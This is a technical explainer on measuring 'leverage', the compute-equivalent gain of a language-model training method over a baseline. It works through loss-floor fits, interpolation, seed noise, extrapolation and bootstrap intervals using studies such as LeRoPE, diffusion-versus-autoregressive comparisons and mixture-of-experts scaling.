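The LeRoPE study shows how much the choice of floor can matter. LeRoPE adds 32 learned numbers to a model, one for each frequency the model uses to encode token positions. Karypis and colleagues trained baseline and LeRoPE models at five sizes from 52 million to 2.52 billion parameters, with 20 tokens of web text per parameter. By their count, the training budgets ranged from about 1.2 × 10^17 to 7.1 × 10^20 FLOPs. LeRoPE had the lower loss at every size, by 0.003 to 0.010 nats.

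The best fit to the baseline has a floor of 0.641. To see how firmly the five runs support this value, they fixed the floor at several others, refitted the remaining constants and calculated the leverage again:

| Floor E | Exponent b | Typical error of fit (nats) | 52M | 217M | 608M | 1.34B | 2.52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.0064 | 1.028 | 1.118 | 1.090 | 1.031 | 0.952 |
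| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.0038 | 1.043 | 1.089 | 1.069 | 1.034 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.0018 | 1.055 | 1.065 | 1.052 | 1.036 | 1.008 |
| 0.641 | 0.057 | 0.0005 | 1.064 | 1.047 | 1.039 | 1.039 | 1.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.062 | 0.0022 | 1.075 | 1.024 | 1.022 | 1.043 | 1.063 |
| 1.0 | 0.069 | 0.0055 | 1.090 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 1.051 | 1.118 |

With any floor from 0.3 to 1.0, the fitted curve matches the baseline losses to within 0.006 nats. The curves would look almost identical on a chart, and even the worst explains more than 99.9 percent of the variance in the losses. But the leverage at the largest size ranges from 0.982 to 1.118, depending on the floor. A value below 1 must be wrong, because the method reached a lower loss than the baseline with the same compute. The floor also affects the trend as models grow beyond 217 million parameters, where the gain seems to disappear with a floor of 0.3 but increase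 with a floor of 1.0.

The cause is the small misfit at the largest size. With a floor of 1.0, the curve passes about 0.007 nats above the baseline's largest run, so that run would have a leverage of about 1.08 over itself. With a floor of 0.3, the curve passes about 0.005 nats below the run. Both errors are larger than the method's real advantage at that size, about 0.0033 nats.

The range of 0.3 to 1.0 for the floor is probably too wide. Karypis and colleagues argue that noise between runs could move the best floor across all of it, but they measured noise of only 0.001 to 0.002 nats for most settings, and the fit with a floor of 1.0 is off by 0.0055. Judging by how fast the error grows in the table, noise of 0.001 nats in each run gives the floor a standard error of about 0.035. With noise of 0.002 nats, floors between about 0.5 and 0.8 remain plausible. The leverage at the largest size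 would then be between 1.01 and 1.06, which is still too wide a range to say much about a gain of 3 percent.

Taking only the slope from the fit removes most of this uncertainty. A gap of 0.0033 nats then gives a leverage of 1.033 with a floor of 0.3 and 1.037 with a floor of 1.0.

### Straight lines between the runs

Karypis and colleagues calculate their main results from straight lines drawn between neighbouring baseline runs and use the fitted curve only as a check. The lines pass through every baseline run, so a method with a lower loss than the baseline at the same compute always has a leverage above 1.

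The choice between a linear and a logarithmic compute axis matters when interpolating between runs with very different budgets. At 217 million parameters, the baseline's loss is 2.9035 and the method's is 2.8978. The next baseline run used 9.5 times as much compute and reached 2.6304, so the method's loss is 2.1 percent of the way there. On a linear axis, this corresponds to 18 percent more compute, or a leverage of 1.18. On a logarithmic axis, the leverage is 9.5^0.021, or 1.05, which agrees with the fitted curve. The linear axis used by Ferbach and colleagues does little harm because their neighbouring budgets differ by a factor of only 2 to 7.

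A small bias remains even on the logarithmic axis. Between two runs, the true curve lies below the straight line, so the line slightly overestimates the baseline's compute. Beyond the last run, the extended line is too steep and underestimates it. The reported leverage of 1.034 at the largest size relies on such an extension, so apart from noise it is probably slightly too low.

The straight-line and fitted-curve estimates never differ by more than 0.009. At the three largest sizes, the straight lines give 1.047, 1.032 and 1.034, and the fitted curve gives 1.039, 1.039 and 1.031. Reporting both is a sensible check when the gain is small and the ladder is sparse.

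### Noise between runs

Most of the noise comes from the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a model of about 50 million parameters five times with different seeds, and the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. The limited size of the validation set contributed only 0.0006 nats. Because the variances of independent errors add, a larger validation set would hardly have reduced the total noise. Higher learning rates or smaller batches made the noise between seeds up to three times as large.

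Karypis and colleagues used matched seeds, so the baseline and the method started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. Some of the random variation should then affect both runs and cancel in the difference in loss. They say that this happens, but their results support it in only one of three comparisons. At 217 million parameters, the difference in loss would have a standard deviation of √(0.0010² + 0.0019²) = 0.0021 nats if the runs were independent, and the observed standard deviation is 0.0019. At 608 million parameters, both standard deviations are 0.0010.

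Matching did help against another version of the baseline, whose frequencies use a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000. The expected value is 0.0028 and the observed value is 0.0008. Three seeds give only rough estimates of noise, and matching requires no extra compute, so it is worth doing even though it may not reduce the noise much.

Repeating runs with different seeds helps more reliably. The main ladder used one seed and gave a gap of 0.0051 nats at 608 million parameters, which corresponds to a leverage of about 1.05 on the fitted slope. The average gap over three seeds is 0.0040 nats, for a leverage of 1.04, so part of the apparent gain was luck.

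The comparison with the other base also shows that the baseline's settings can matter more than the fit. Raising the base to 500,000 adds no parameters but achieved about 60 percent of LeRoPE's improvement. At 217 million parameters, LeRoPE's average leverage is about 1.05 over the standard baseline but only about 1.02 over the baseline with the raised base.

### One floor or a floor for each recipe

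When researchers fit curves to both recipes, they must decide whether the two share a floor, E. In theory, E depends on the validation text and the tokeniser but not on the optimiser. A shared floor is therefore a reasonable assumption if the two recipes train the same network on the same data and differ only in the optimiser. Ferbach and colleagues make this assumption for their five optimisers.

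A shared floor also prevents noise from creating a false difference between floors. The standard error estimated above for noisy runs is 0.07, so two separately fitted floors could easily differ by 0.1 nats even when the true floors are equal. This difference hardly affects the curves near the runs, but its effect grows at larger budgets.

There are also good reasons to fit separate floors. Text becomes more predictable with more context, so a model limited to a short context has a higher floor than one with a long context. Different training data can also change the lowest loss a recipe can reach on the same validation text. The fitted floor can depend on tuning as well. In the HyperP study, the same optimiser on the same data had very different floors under different learning-rate rules. Forcing a shared floor on such ladders would shift the effect of bad tuning into the exponents.

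Fitting several curves with a shared floor doesn't make the floor much easier to estimate. Karypis and colleagues fitted the baseline, LeRoPE and a third variant together, with one shared floor but separate values of A and b. The best floor was 0.643, almost the same as before, and the leverage changed by less than 0.001. Every shared floor from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted to within 0.006 nats. The three curves are nearly parallel, so they bend in the same way and add little information about the floor.

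Sharing the floor helps when the method's loss also comes from a fitted curve. If the floor is wrong, both curves differ from their runs' measured losses by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so most of the error cancels in the leverage. In the table above, the method's loss is measured, so this error does not cancel.

Some researchers share the exponent as well, which is a much stronger assumption. If both recipes have the same E and b, then

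ρ = (A_base / A_method)^(1/b),

and the loss no longer appears in the formula. The leverage is the same at every scale because the formula allows nothing else. Wu and colleagues use a joint fit of this kind to estimate how much extra compute a model needs to match a text-only model's text loss if it also trains on images. With 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 image tokens per text token, the answers are 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 percent. These are reasonable averages over the budgets they covered, but the fit can't show whether the percentages change with scale.

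It is therefore best to fit the curves twice, once with a shared floor and once with separate floors. If both fits give similar leverage at the budgets of interest, the choice between them doesn't matter. If they don't, the runs aren't enough to determine which fit is right, and the leverage should be reported with a range.

### The Skaling form

Some baselines have runs at many combinations of model size and data instead of a single ladder. The Chinchilla formula implies that the benefit of extra data is the same for every model size. Videau and colleagues tested this on a public set of 404 runs by estimating the slopes of the loss directly. They found that larger models gain more from extra data. The extra power in their Skaling law, k, allows for this:

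L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two main datasets, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On a set of code models and on the original Chinchilla data, it was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

Ajroldi and colleagues tested the law on separate data. They fitted both formulas to models of up to 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses of 1.7-billion-parameter models. The typical error was 0.0174 nats for the Chinchilla formula and 0.0056 for Skaling. Near those losses, the errors correspond to differences of about 21 and 6 percent in compute. Their k was 0.41, in line with the earlier estimates.

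The new exponent makes the floor even harder to interpret. A k below 1 makes the penalties shrink more slowly, so the formula can fit a flattening curve with a lower floor. On the public dataset, the floor fell from 0.45 nats with the Chinchilla formula to 0.03 with Skaling. None of the runs came close to levelling off, so the data aren't enough to distinguish a slowly shrinking penalty from a constant. Videau and colleagues don't take the lower floor to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

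For leverage, the change is smaller than it looks. The power k doesn't affect where the minimum lies at a fixed budget, so the best split between size and data has the same formula as before. Along the compute-optimal frontier, the loss is still E plus a single power law, now with the exponent k·αβ/(α+β). For Ajroldi and colleagues' data, this gives

L = 1.03 + 60.9·C^(−0.084).

Their Chinchilla fit has a floor of 1.42 and a frontier exponent of 0.133. At a loss of 2.1 nats, near the lowest they measured, the slope b(L − E) is 0.090 with Skaling and 0.091 with Chinchilla. A loss gap of 0.01 nats therefore corresponds to a compute difference of about 12 percent under either formula.

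A developer who keeps the number of tokens per parameter fixed may not need a two-variable formula. Videau and colleagues also fitted a separate power law with a floor at each ratio and used it to predict the runs that used the most compute. At ratios of 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, these fits had an average error of 0.77 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for Skaling and 3.47 percent for the Chinchilla formula. But at a loss of 2.5 nats, an error of 0.77 percent is about 0.02 nats, several times the gap that LeRoPE produced.

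## Reading the ratio inside and beyond the measured range

Even with a good fit, the leverage can differ from one loss to another, so researchers must choose a reading point, the loss at which they compare the two recipes' compute. If both recipes have runs on either side of that loss, the fitted curves only interpolate between measurements. Otherwise, at least one of the two compute figures is a prediction. In an October 2026 study of diffusion language models, for example, the two recipes differ about tenfold in compute, and the choice of reading point noticeably changes the leverage.

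### Diffusion against autoregressive models

The language models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model is instead trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. It can produce several tokens at once, so it can generate text faster than an autoregressive model, but it needs more training compute to reach the same loss. Nie and colleagues (2025) estimated that it needs about 16 times as much, a figure that later papers often repeat. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) reproduced this ratio on the same text collection in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They found a ratio of about 14 with a less noisy training objective, and ratios of 23 and 32 for two other kinds of diffusion model.

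Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to measure the gap again. They compared ten designs at five budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, with seven to ten model sizes at each budget. For each design, they fitted a parabola at each budget, took its lowest point, and fitted a power law without a floor to the five results. Their detailed FLOP count includes attention and the output head. Attention scores account for 29 percent of the training FLOPs in their smallest diffusion model and 17 percent in an autoregressive model of the same size, so the 6ND estimate would have favoured diffusion.

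Wang and colleagues also changed how they scored the diffusion models. Unlike an autoregressive model's loss, a diffusion model's loss depends on the order in which it fills in the tokens. The usual score averages over random orders and gives only an upper bound on the loss. In practice, these models usually fill in the token they are most confident about first, so Wang and colleagues calculated the exact likelihood for that order. This reduced the gap for the same trained models from 17.8, which was close to the published 16, to 12.8. The two scores differ by only about 0.05 nats at 10^20 FLOPs.

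Newer designs narrowed the gap further. Block diffusion generates text in short blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. An encoder-decoder version uses one part of the network to read the finished text and another to fill in the current block, which reduces the compute needed for each training step.

| Diffusion design | Compute multiple, old score | Compute multiple, exact score | Leverage, exact score |
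|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence at once | 17.8 | 12.8 | 0.08 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, single network | 16.5 | 9.6 | 0.10 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder-decoder | 12.0 | 7.8 | 0.13 |
| Blocks of 16, encoder-decoder | 9.8 | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of 8, encoder-decoder | 7.1 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Blocks of 4, encoder-decoder | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

The study's compute multiple is the inverse of leverage. With diffusion as the method and the autoregressive model as the baseline, a multiple of 12.8 corresponds to a leverage of 0.078.

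All these figures come from one random seed and one learning rate, which Wang and colleagues kept from the earlier study for consistency. Separate tuning for each design and size could change the figures.

### Two readings of the same curves

The published fits for the autoregressive model and the whole-sequence diffusion model are

L_AR = 40.95·C^(−0.0618) and L_diff = 57.87·C^(−0.0659).

At 10^20 FLOPs, the diffusion curve gives a loss of 2.783 nats. The autoregressive curve reaches this loss at

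C = (40.95 / 2.783)^(1/0.0618) ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 FLOPs,

so the gap is 12.7. (The published 12.8 uses the diffusion loss from the parabola at that budget instead of the fitted curve.) The autoregressive runs start at 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, so this reading is inside their range, and the exact shape of the curve hardly matters. A straight line on logarithmic axes between the best autoregressive runs at the two smallest budgets gives almost the same gap, about 12.6.

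The earlier study by Nie and colleagues started from the autoregressive model's loss instead. At 10^20 FLOPs, the autoregressive curve gives 2.378 nats, and the diffusion curve reaches that loss at about 1.08 × 10^21 FLOPs. The gap is now 10.8, but it relies on a point almost eleven times beyond the largest diffusion run. (Wang and colleagues get 10.5 for this reading because they use the measured autoregressive loss.)

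Both calculations are correct. The diffusion curve has the larger exponent, so the fitted gap narrows as the loss falls. The second reading is smaller because it is taken at a lower loss. For the encoder-decoder with blocks of 32, the exponents are closer (0.0624 and 0.0618), and so are the readings (7.8 and 7.4).

In the second reading, the autoregressive model is the method, diffusion is the baseline, and the leverage ρ is 10.8 instead of 0.079. The first reading is better supported because both recipes have runs near its loss.

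Rounding in the published constants also affects the gap. Because the two exponents are printed to four decimal places, the gap could be anywhere between 11.8 and 13.6. If the exponents were rounded to 0.06 and 0.07 and the coefficients left unchanged, the diffusion model would appear to have the lower loss at 10^20 FLOPs, 2.30 nats against 2.58.

The problem comes from the form of the equation, because the coefficient is the loss at a budget of one FLOP, twenty orders of magnitude from the data. Writing the same law relative to a budget inside the measured range avoids most of it:

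L_AR = 2.378·(C / 10^20)^(−0.0618).

With both laws in this form, rounding the autoregressive exponent to 0.06 changes the gap only from 12.7 to about 13.7.

### When the method wins

Most published leverage figures describe a method that beats its baseline, and these are harder to interpret. At the top of the ladder, the method's loss is lower than any baseline run's, so finding C_base requires extending the baseline's curve beyond its largest run by a factor of ρ. Higher leverage therefore depends on more extrapolation. A leverage of 1.03 requires extending the curve by only 3 percent, while a leverage of 3 requires predicting the baseline's loss at three times its largest budget.

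If the baseline has a floor and the fit leaves it out, the extended curve falls too fast and the leverage is too low. Suppose the straight line matches both the height and the slope of the true curve at the largest run, where the loss is L₀. Expanding both curves around that point gives

ln ρ_line ≈ ln ρ − (b·E / 2L₀)·(ln ρ)².

The error therefore grows with the square of ln ρ. With a floor of 1.5 nats, an exponent of 0.147 and L₀ = 2.39, the error is negligible for a leverage of 1.1, about 1 percent for 1.6, 5 percent for 3 and 21 percent for 10. In practice it is usually larger, because a line fitted to the whole ladder also has the wrong height and slope at the top of the ladder.

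Researchers can avoid this extension if the method has its own ladder of runs, by finding the compute at which the method reached the baseline's lowest measured loss. In the HyperP experiments, Muon's largest run finished at 1.8785 nats. Interpolating between the two largest HyperP runs shows that HyperP reached this loss with about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, which gives a leverage of 1.57. This is close to the published 1.58, although it applies to a somewhat smaller HyperP run.

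### A test at three times the largest budget

Wang and colleagues tested their extrapolation at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. They trained the autoregressive model and two encoder-decoder designs at three sizes each, chosen to bracket the predicted optimum. All three did worse than their laws predicted:

| Model | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Predicted compute multiple | Multiple from measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
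| Autoregressive | 2.223 | 2.247 | – | – |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 16 | 2.480 | 2.508 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Encoder-decoder, blocks of 32 | 2.517 | 2.544 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

The errors are about 1.1 percent of the loss, but they are proportionally larger when converted to compute. The autoregressive run reached only the loss that the law predicts for 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs.

Wang and colleagues reply that the study is about the gap in loss between the designs, which the fitted laws predicted closely. The laws predicted gaps of 0.257 and 0.294 nats, and the measured gaps were 0.262 and 0.297. Wang and colleagues attribute the error shared by both designs' predictions to the lack of a loss floor in the laws, and they treat the fitted exponents as valid only within the measured range.

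Their reply holds for the gap in nats but not for the compute multiple. The last column of the table uses the autoregressive law at around 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, where it fits its runs well. The autoregressive error at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs therefore does not affect the multiple and cannot cancel the diffusion models' error. Both multiples are about 20 percent higher than predicted. Using straight lines between the autoregressive runs instead of the law gives even higher values, 7.4 and 9.6. The headline result of 7.8 at 10^20 FLOPs still holds, but the gap seems to widen above that compute level.

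A joint fit with one shared floor removes most of the error. The best floor is about 1.5 nats, which brings all three predictions to within 0.007 nats of the measured losses. But the original five budgets don't determine the floor well, since every value from 1.2 to 1.8 nats fits them almost equally well. The floor may also not be the whole explanation, because every model size used the same learning rate, and if that rate was too high for the largest models, it would bend the curves in the same way.

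The floor also changes the predicted trend. Without a floor, the exponents are 0.062 for the autoregressive model and 0.063 for the encoder-decoder with blocks of 16, so the gap narrows slowly with scale. With a floor of 1.5, the exponents are 0.147 and 0.131, so the gap widens. For a diffusion run of 10^22 FLOPs, the extrapolated multiple is about 5 without the floor and about 11 with it.

The autoregressive run at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs also makes it possible to check the extension needed for a winning method. Imagine a method that reached 2.2468 nats with 10^20 FLOPs. The autoregressive model needed 3 × 10^20 FLOPs to get there, so the method's leverage would be 3, apart from noise. The table shows what a researcher would have calculated from the five smaller budgets alone, using the published fits with different shared floors:

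| Shared floor E | Typical error of fit (nats) | Predicted autoregressive loss at 3 × 10^20 | Calculated leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0059 | 2.223 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.0041 | 2.238 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.0037 | 2.243 | 2.9 |
| 1.4 | 0.0032 | 2.249 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.0031 | 2.254 | 3.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.0032 | 2.258 | 3.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.0039 | 2.271 | 3.9 |

Fits with loss floors of 1.2 and 1.8 match the smaller runs about equally well but give leverages of 2.9 and 3.9. Extrapolating by a factor of three is therefore enough to make the floor one of the largest sources of error.

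### Infinite leverage at finite compute

Unequal floors cause a more serious problem. Let subscript 1 stand for the baseline and 2 for the method, and suppose the method's fitted floor is lower, so that E₂ < E₁. Kallusky and colleagues' formula for two fitted curves divides A₁ by E₂ + A₂·C^(−b₂) − E₁, the distance between the method's loss and the baseline's floor. This distance shrinks as C grows and reaches zero when A₂·C^(−b₂) = E₁ − E₂, which happens at

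C_∞ = (A₂ / (E₁ − E₂))^(1/b₂).

At this budget the method's loss equals the baseline's floor, so the ratio is infinite. At larger budgets, according to the fits, no amount of baseline compute can match the method's loss.

The ratio becomes unreliable well before that point. With a baseline exponent of 0.116, halving the distance to the floor multiplies C_base by almost 400. HyperP's fitted floor is 0.85 and Muon's is 1.23. Curves with these floors through the published losses give a leverage of about 5 at 10^23 FLOPs and 27 at 10^24, and the leverage becomes infinite near 3 × 10^26.

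Muon might still be able to match HyperP, because both train the same network on the same text and their fitted floors are uncertain.

If the method's fitted floor is the higher one, the leverage instead falls towards zero, even if the method wins every measured comparison. The method's loss levels off at E₂, which the baseline reaches with a fixed amount of compute, (A₁ / (E₂ − E₁))^(1/b₁), so at large budgets the leverage shrinks in proportion to 1/C. When researchers fit the two floors separately, the predicted winner at large budgets therefore depends on the sign of a small and uncertain difference. With a shared floor, the ratio stays finite at every budget.

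### How far extrapolation has worked

Some scaling laws do predict the results of much larger runs. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, is one of the better examples.

It fitted a law to models trained with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and predicted the losses of five later models to within 1 percent, the largest of which used 113 times as much compute. But under the autoregressive law above, a 1 percent error in loss corresponds to an error of about 18 percent in compute, which is enough to hide a leverage of 1.1.

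In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. They saw no law with 4 hyperparameter configurations per size, one that extrapolated poorly with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, and they prefer to use small models for qualitative conclusions, such as which of two designs improves more with size. Ajroldi and colleagues found that their laws extrapolated well over roughly a factor of ten, but they leave open whether the laws hold much further.

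Predicting where two curves cross is harder than predicting either curve. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the model size at which an ensemble of two models would outperform a single one. Changing the assumed floor from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte raised the estimate for one family of models from 2.9 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion parameters. This range doesn't account for noise between seeds or errors in the form of the law.

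### An interval for leverage

A leverage figure should come with an interval that covers at least the noise in the method's run and in the baseline's curve. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which creates many artificial versions of the data, repeats the whole calculation on each and measures how much the results vary. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) resampled its training runs 1,500 times and refitted its scaling law each time. For leverage, ρ should be calculated separately from each refit, because errors in E, A and b are strongly correlated and their effects largely cancel near the runs. Combining three separate error bars would ignore that correlation and give a misleading interval.

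Runs that share a budget or an architecture may also share errors, so *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a study of looped models, resampled whole groups of runs with the same budget and architecture. It estimated the exponent for the value of repeated layers at 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

Resampling works badly for a ladder of five runs. Drawing five runs with replacement gives three or fewer different runs 58 percent of the time, and in those cases a curve with three constants either passes through all of them exactly or has no unique solution. About a third of the draws leave out the largest run.

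It is better to keep all the budgets and vary the losses. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) does this by multiplying the residuals by random factors, adding them back to the fitted curve and refitting, 4,000 times for some of its laws. With only five runs, however, the residuals understate the noise because the curve has already adapted to it. With three fitted constants, they are typically only about 63 percent as large as the noise itself. Repeated seeds give a better estimate, and the procedure is then:

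1. Fit the baseline's curve and record the fitted loss at each budget.
2. Estimate the noise between runs by training at least one size with several seeds.
3. Add random noise of that size to each fitted loss and refit the curve.
4. Add noise to the method's loss too, and calculate ρ from the new curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the values.

In some repetitions, the baseline's floor may lie above the method's loss, which makes ρ infinite. These results belong in the interval as very large values, because discarding them would make the upper limit too low. If they make up more than 2.5 percent of all repetitions, the data do not support any finite upper limit.

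The next table gives approximate results for the worked example's curve, L = 0.641 + 26.4·C^(−0.0574). The results are for five baseline runs spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, one run of the method at 10^20 FLOPs, and noise of 0.002 nats in every run. The middle columns give the standard error of the baseline's curve at C_base, as a multiple of that noise.

| True leverage | Curve error, no floor | Curve error, fitted floor | 95% interval, fitted floor |
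|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.04–1.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.41–1.59 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.8–3.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 8.6–11.6 |

The fit without a floor looks more precise because it cannot bend, but its error column leaves out the bias from the missing floor.

For a quick estimate, researchers can calculate the interval from the covariance of the fitted constants, as *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) does for predicted performance. This method multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on the number of runs minus the number of constants. With five runs and three constants, the factor is 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. Measuring the noise separately with repeated seeds avoids much of this increase.

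### What an interval leaves out

Some published intervals are narrower than they should be. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refits its law 100 times, each time on a random 90 percent of the data drawn without replacement. These subsets overlap heavily, so the results vary little. For a simple average, this procedure gives about a third of the true standard error. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) keeps the data fixed and changes only the random starting points of the curve-fitting search. It states that the resulting bands measure the reliability of the search, not the noise in the losses.

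Bootstrapping a single formula doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of formula. For example, Ajroldi and colleagues estimate a loss floor of 1.42 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 1.03 with Skaling, with bootstrap standard errors of 0.25 and 0.09. The smaller standard error can be trusted only if Skaling is the right formula. The simplest remedy is to repeat the calculation with every formula that fits the runs acceptably and report the full range. The bootstrap interval also leaves out error from bad tuning, since a baseline trained with the wrong learning rate can have very little noise.

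The two estimates of the diffusion gap show how much these omissions matter. If the loss at each budget has an error of 0.2 percent, roughly the size of the study's residuals, the gap of 12.8 has a 95 percent interval of about 11.9 to 13.8. The extrapolated gap of 10.5 has an only somewhat wider interval, about 9.4 to 11.8. But the second interval assumes that the diffusion power law holds for another factor of ten in compute, and the encoder-decoder fits were already off by 1.1 percent when extrapolated by a factor of three.

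A paper that reports leverage should therefore state the baseline's budgets and losses, the loss and budget at which the leverage figure applies, and how far the curve extends beyond the baseline's runs. It should also give the formula and floor, the number of seeds, and the interval, along with any sources of uncertainty it leaves out. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) does this last part well by stating next to its intervals that they exclude uncertainty from training seeds and from fitting the laws.

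For the diffusion study, such a statement could read: "At 10^20 FLOPs and 2.78 nats, whole-sequence diffusion has a leverage of 0.078 over the autoregressive baseline (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.084). This loss is within the baseline's measured range of 2.39 to 2.84 nats. The interval assumes an error of 0.2 percent in each loss and excludes errors from tuning and from the choice of a power law without a floor. All runs used one seed and one learning rate."

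## Why the ratio grows, shrinks or stays constant

A leverage of 1.4 at 10^20 FLOPs helps a developer plan a run of 10^24 FLOPs only if the ratio stays the same over that range or changes predictably. How the ratio changes with compute depends mostly on the exponents of the two power laws.

### From two power laws to one trend

Suppose the baseline and the method share a floor E, so that their losses are

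L = E + A_base·C^(−b_base) and L = E + A_method·C^(−b_method).

With compute C, the method ends A_method·C^(−b_method) above the floor. The baseline reaches the same height when A_base·C_base^(−b_base) equals this value. Solving for C_base and dividing by C gives

ρ = (A_base / A_method)^(1/b_base) · C^(b_method/b_base − 1).

If the exponents are equal, ρ = (A_base/A_method)^(1/b) at every compute budget. The method's curve is the baseline's curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic compute axis. With b = 0.05, a method coefficient 3.4 percent lower than the baseline's gives a leverage of 2.

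When leverage is constant, the gap in loss shrinks as compute grows, because the loss curve flattens. On the worked example's curve, a method with a leverage of 1.4 lowers the loss by 0.036 nats at 10^20 FLOPs and by 0.021 nats at 10^24.

If the exponents differ, leverage is a power law in compute. The next table starts from a leverage of 1.4 at 10^20 FLOPs and a baseline exponent of 0.100.

| Method's exponent | Change per tenfold compute | Leverage at 10^22 | Leverage at 10^25 |
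|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | −11% | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| 0.100 | none | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.101 | +2% | 1.47 | 1.57 |
| 0.105 | +12% | 1.76 | 2.49 |
| 0.110 | +26% | 2.22 | 4.43 |

An error of 0.001 in one exponent changes the projection at 10^25 FLOPs by 12 percent. A method that does worse than the baseline in small tests can still have a steeper curve. For example, a method with a leverage of 0.9 at 10^20 FLOPs and an exponent of 0.105 would overtake the baseline at about 8 × 10^20 FLOPs.

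The formula holds only when both methods have the same loss floor. If the floors differ, the ratio eventually goes to infinity or zero. The formula also assumes that both methods are well tuned at every size. In the HyperP experiments, the learning-rate rules alone determined whether the same optimiser's leverage rose or fell.

### A gain that stays near two

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser modification for which the ratio is nearly constant. A weight matrix has both a magnitude and a direction. An ordinary optimiser changes both at once, so a step of a given size turns a small matrix further than a large one. The modification keeps the direction at a fixed norm and learns separate scale factors for the rows and columns. In mixture-of-experts models with 270 million to 810 million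 active parameters, Muon with this modification reached AdamW's loss with roughly half the compute across the range tested.

The range of compute is too narrow to rule out a slow trend in leverage. Active parameters varied threefold and training tokens about sixfold, so compute varied by a factor of around 20. If the modified optimiser's exponent were 5 percent larger than AdamW's, its leverage would grow by about 15 percent over that range, for example from 1.9 to 2.2, and "roughly two" would still describe it.

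The optimisers' learning rates also followed different scaling rules. Hägele and colleagues tuned each optimiser on the smallest model, then lowered the learning rate for longer runs as T^(−0.5) for AdamW and ordinary Muon but as T^(−0.25) for the modified version. They note that they didn't verify the rules for the two baselines in this setting. If AdamW's learning rate fell too quickly, part of the twofold gain at larger sizes would come from poor tuning of AdamW.

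### Mixture-of-experts models: the Ling study

Tian and colleagues, of Ant Group's Ling team, made the most detailed attempt to predict leverage from a model's design. They trained over 300 models, each with up to 28 billion total parameters, and compared mixture-of-experts designs with dense models at budgets from about 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs.

The study first fitted rules for the best learning rate and batch size to a search over compute budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. As compute C increased, the best learning rate fell as C^(−0.15) and the best batch size grew as C^0.36. Mixture-of-experts models needed larger batches than dense models for the best results, probably because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. The rules were fitted on models with four of 64 experts active plus a shared one. They also worked for somewhat sparser and denser models,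 but were not checked on the sparsest designs in the study.

The main experiments changed one feature at a time and kept the compute per token constant. The activation ratio A is the share of experts that process a given token. Tian and colleagues kept two experts active and varied the total from 2 to 256, which lowered A from 100 percent (a dense model) to 0.8 percent. Each step towards a sparser model reduced the loss at every compute budget. They fitted a power law without a floor to each design's losses and converted the curves into leverage over the dense model. Leverage rose as A fell, and for any A it also rose with compute.

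Expert granularity, by contrast, had a best value of about 12 at all budgets. The study defines it as G = 2d/d_expert, where d is the model's width and d_expert is the inner width of one expert, so a higher G means more and smaller experts. As G rose from 2 to 16 and the number of experts from 64 to 512, the loss fell and then rose again. The best G dropped to between 6 and 8 when the researchers weakened the penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Other choices mattered less. A single shared expert was usually best at large budgets, and replacing the first few mixture-of-experts layers with dense ones barely changed the leverage.

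### Working the Ling formula

The joint law combines activation ratio, granularity and compute:

ρ = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²).

Â is an adjusted activation ratio that limits the benefit of extreme sparsity. With the fitted constants, it is almost exactly A + 0.0163. The other constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

The law reproduces the paper's results only if log C is in base 10 and log G is in base 2. The best granularity satisfies log G = 0.117/(2 × 0.0167) = 3.5, so G is 11 if the logarithm is in base 2 but 33 if it is natural. With a natural logarithm for C, the leverage at 10^20 FLOPs would be about 2,000.

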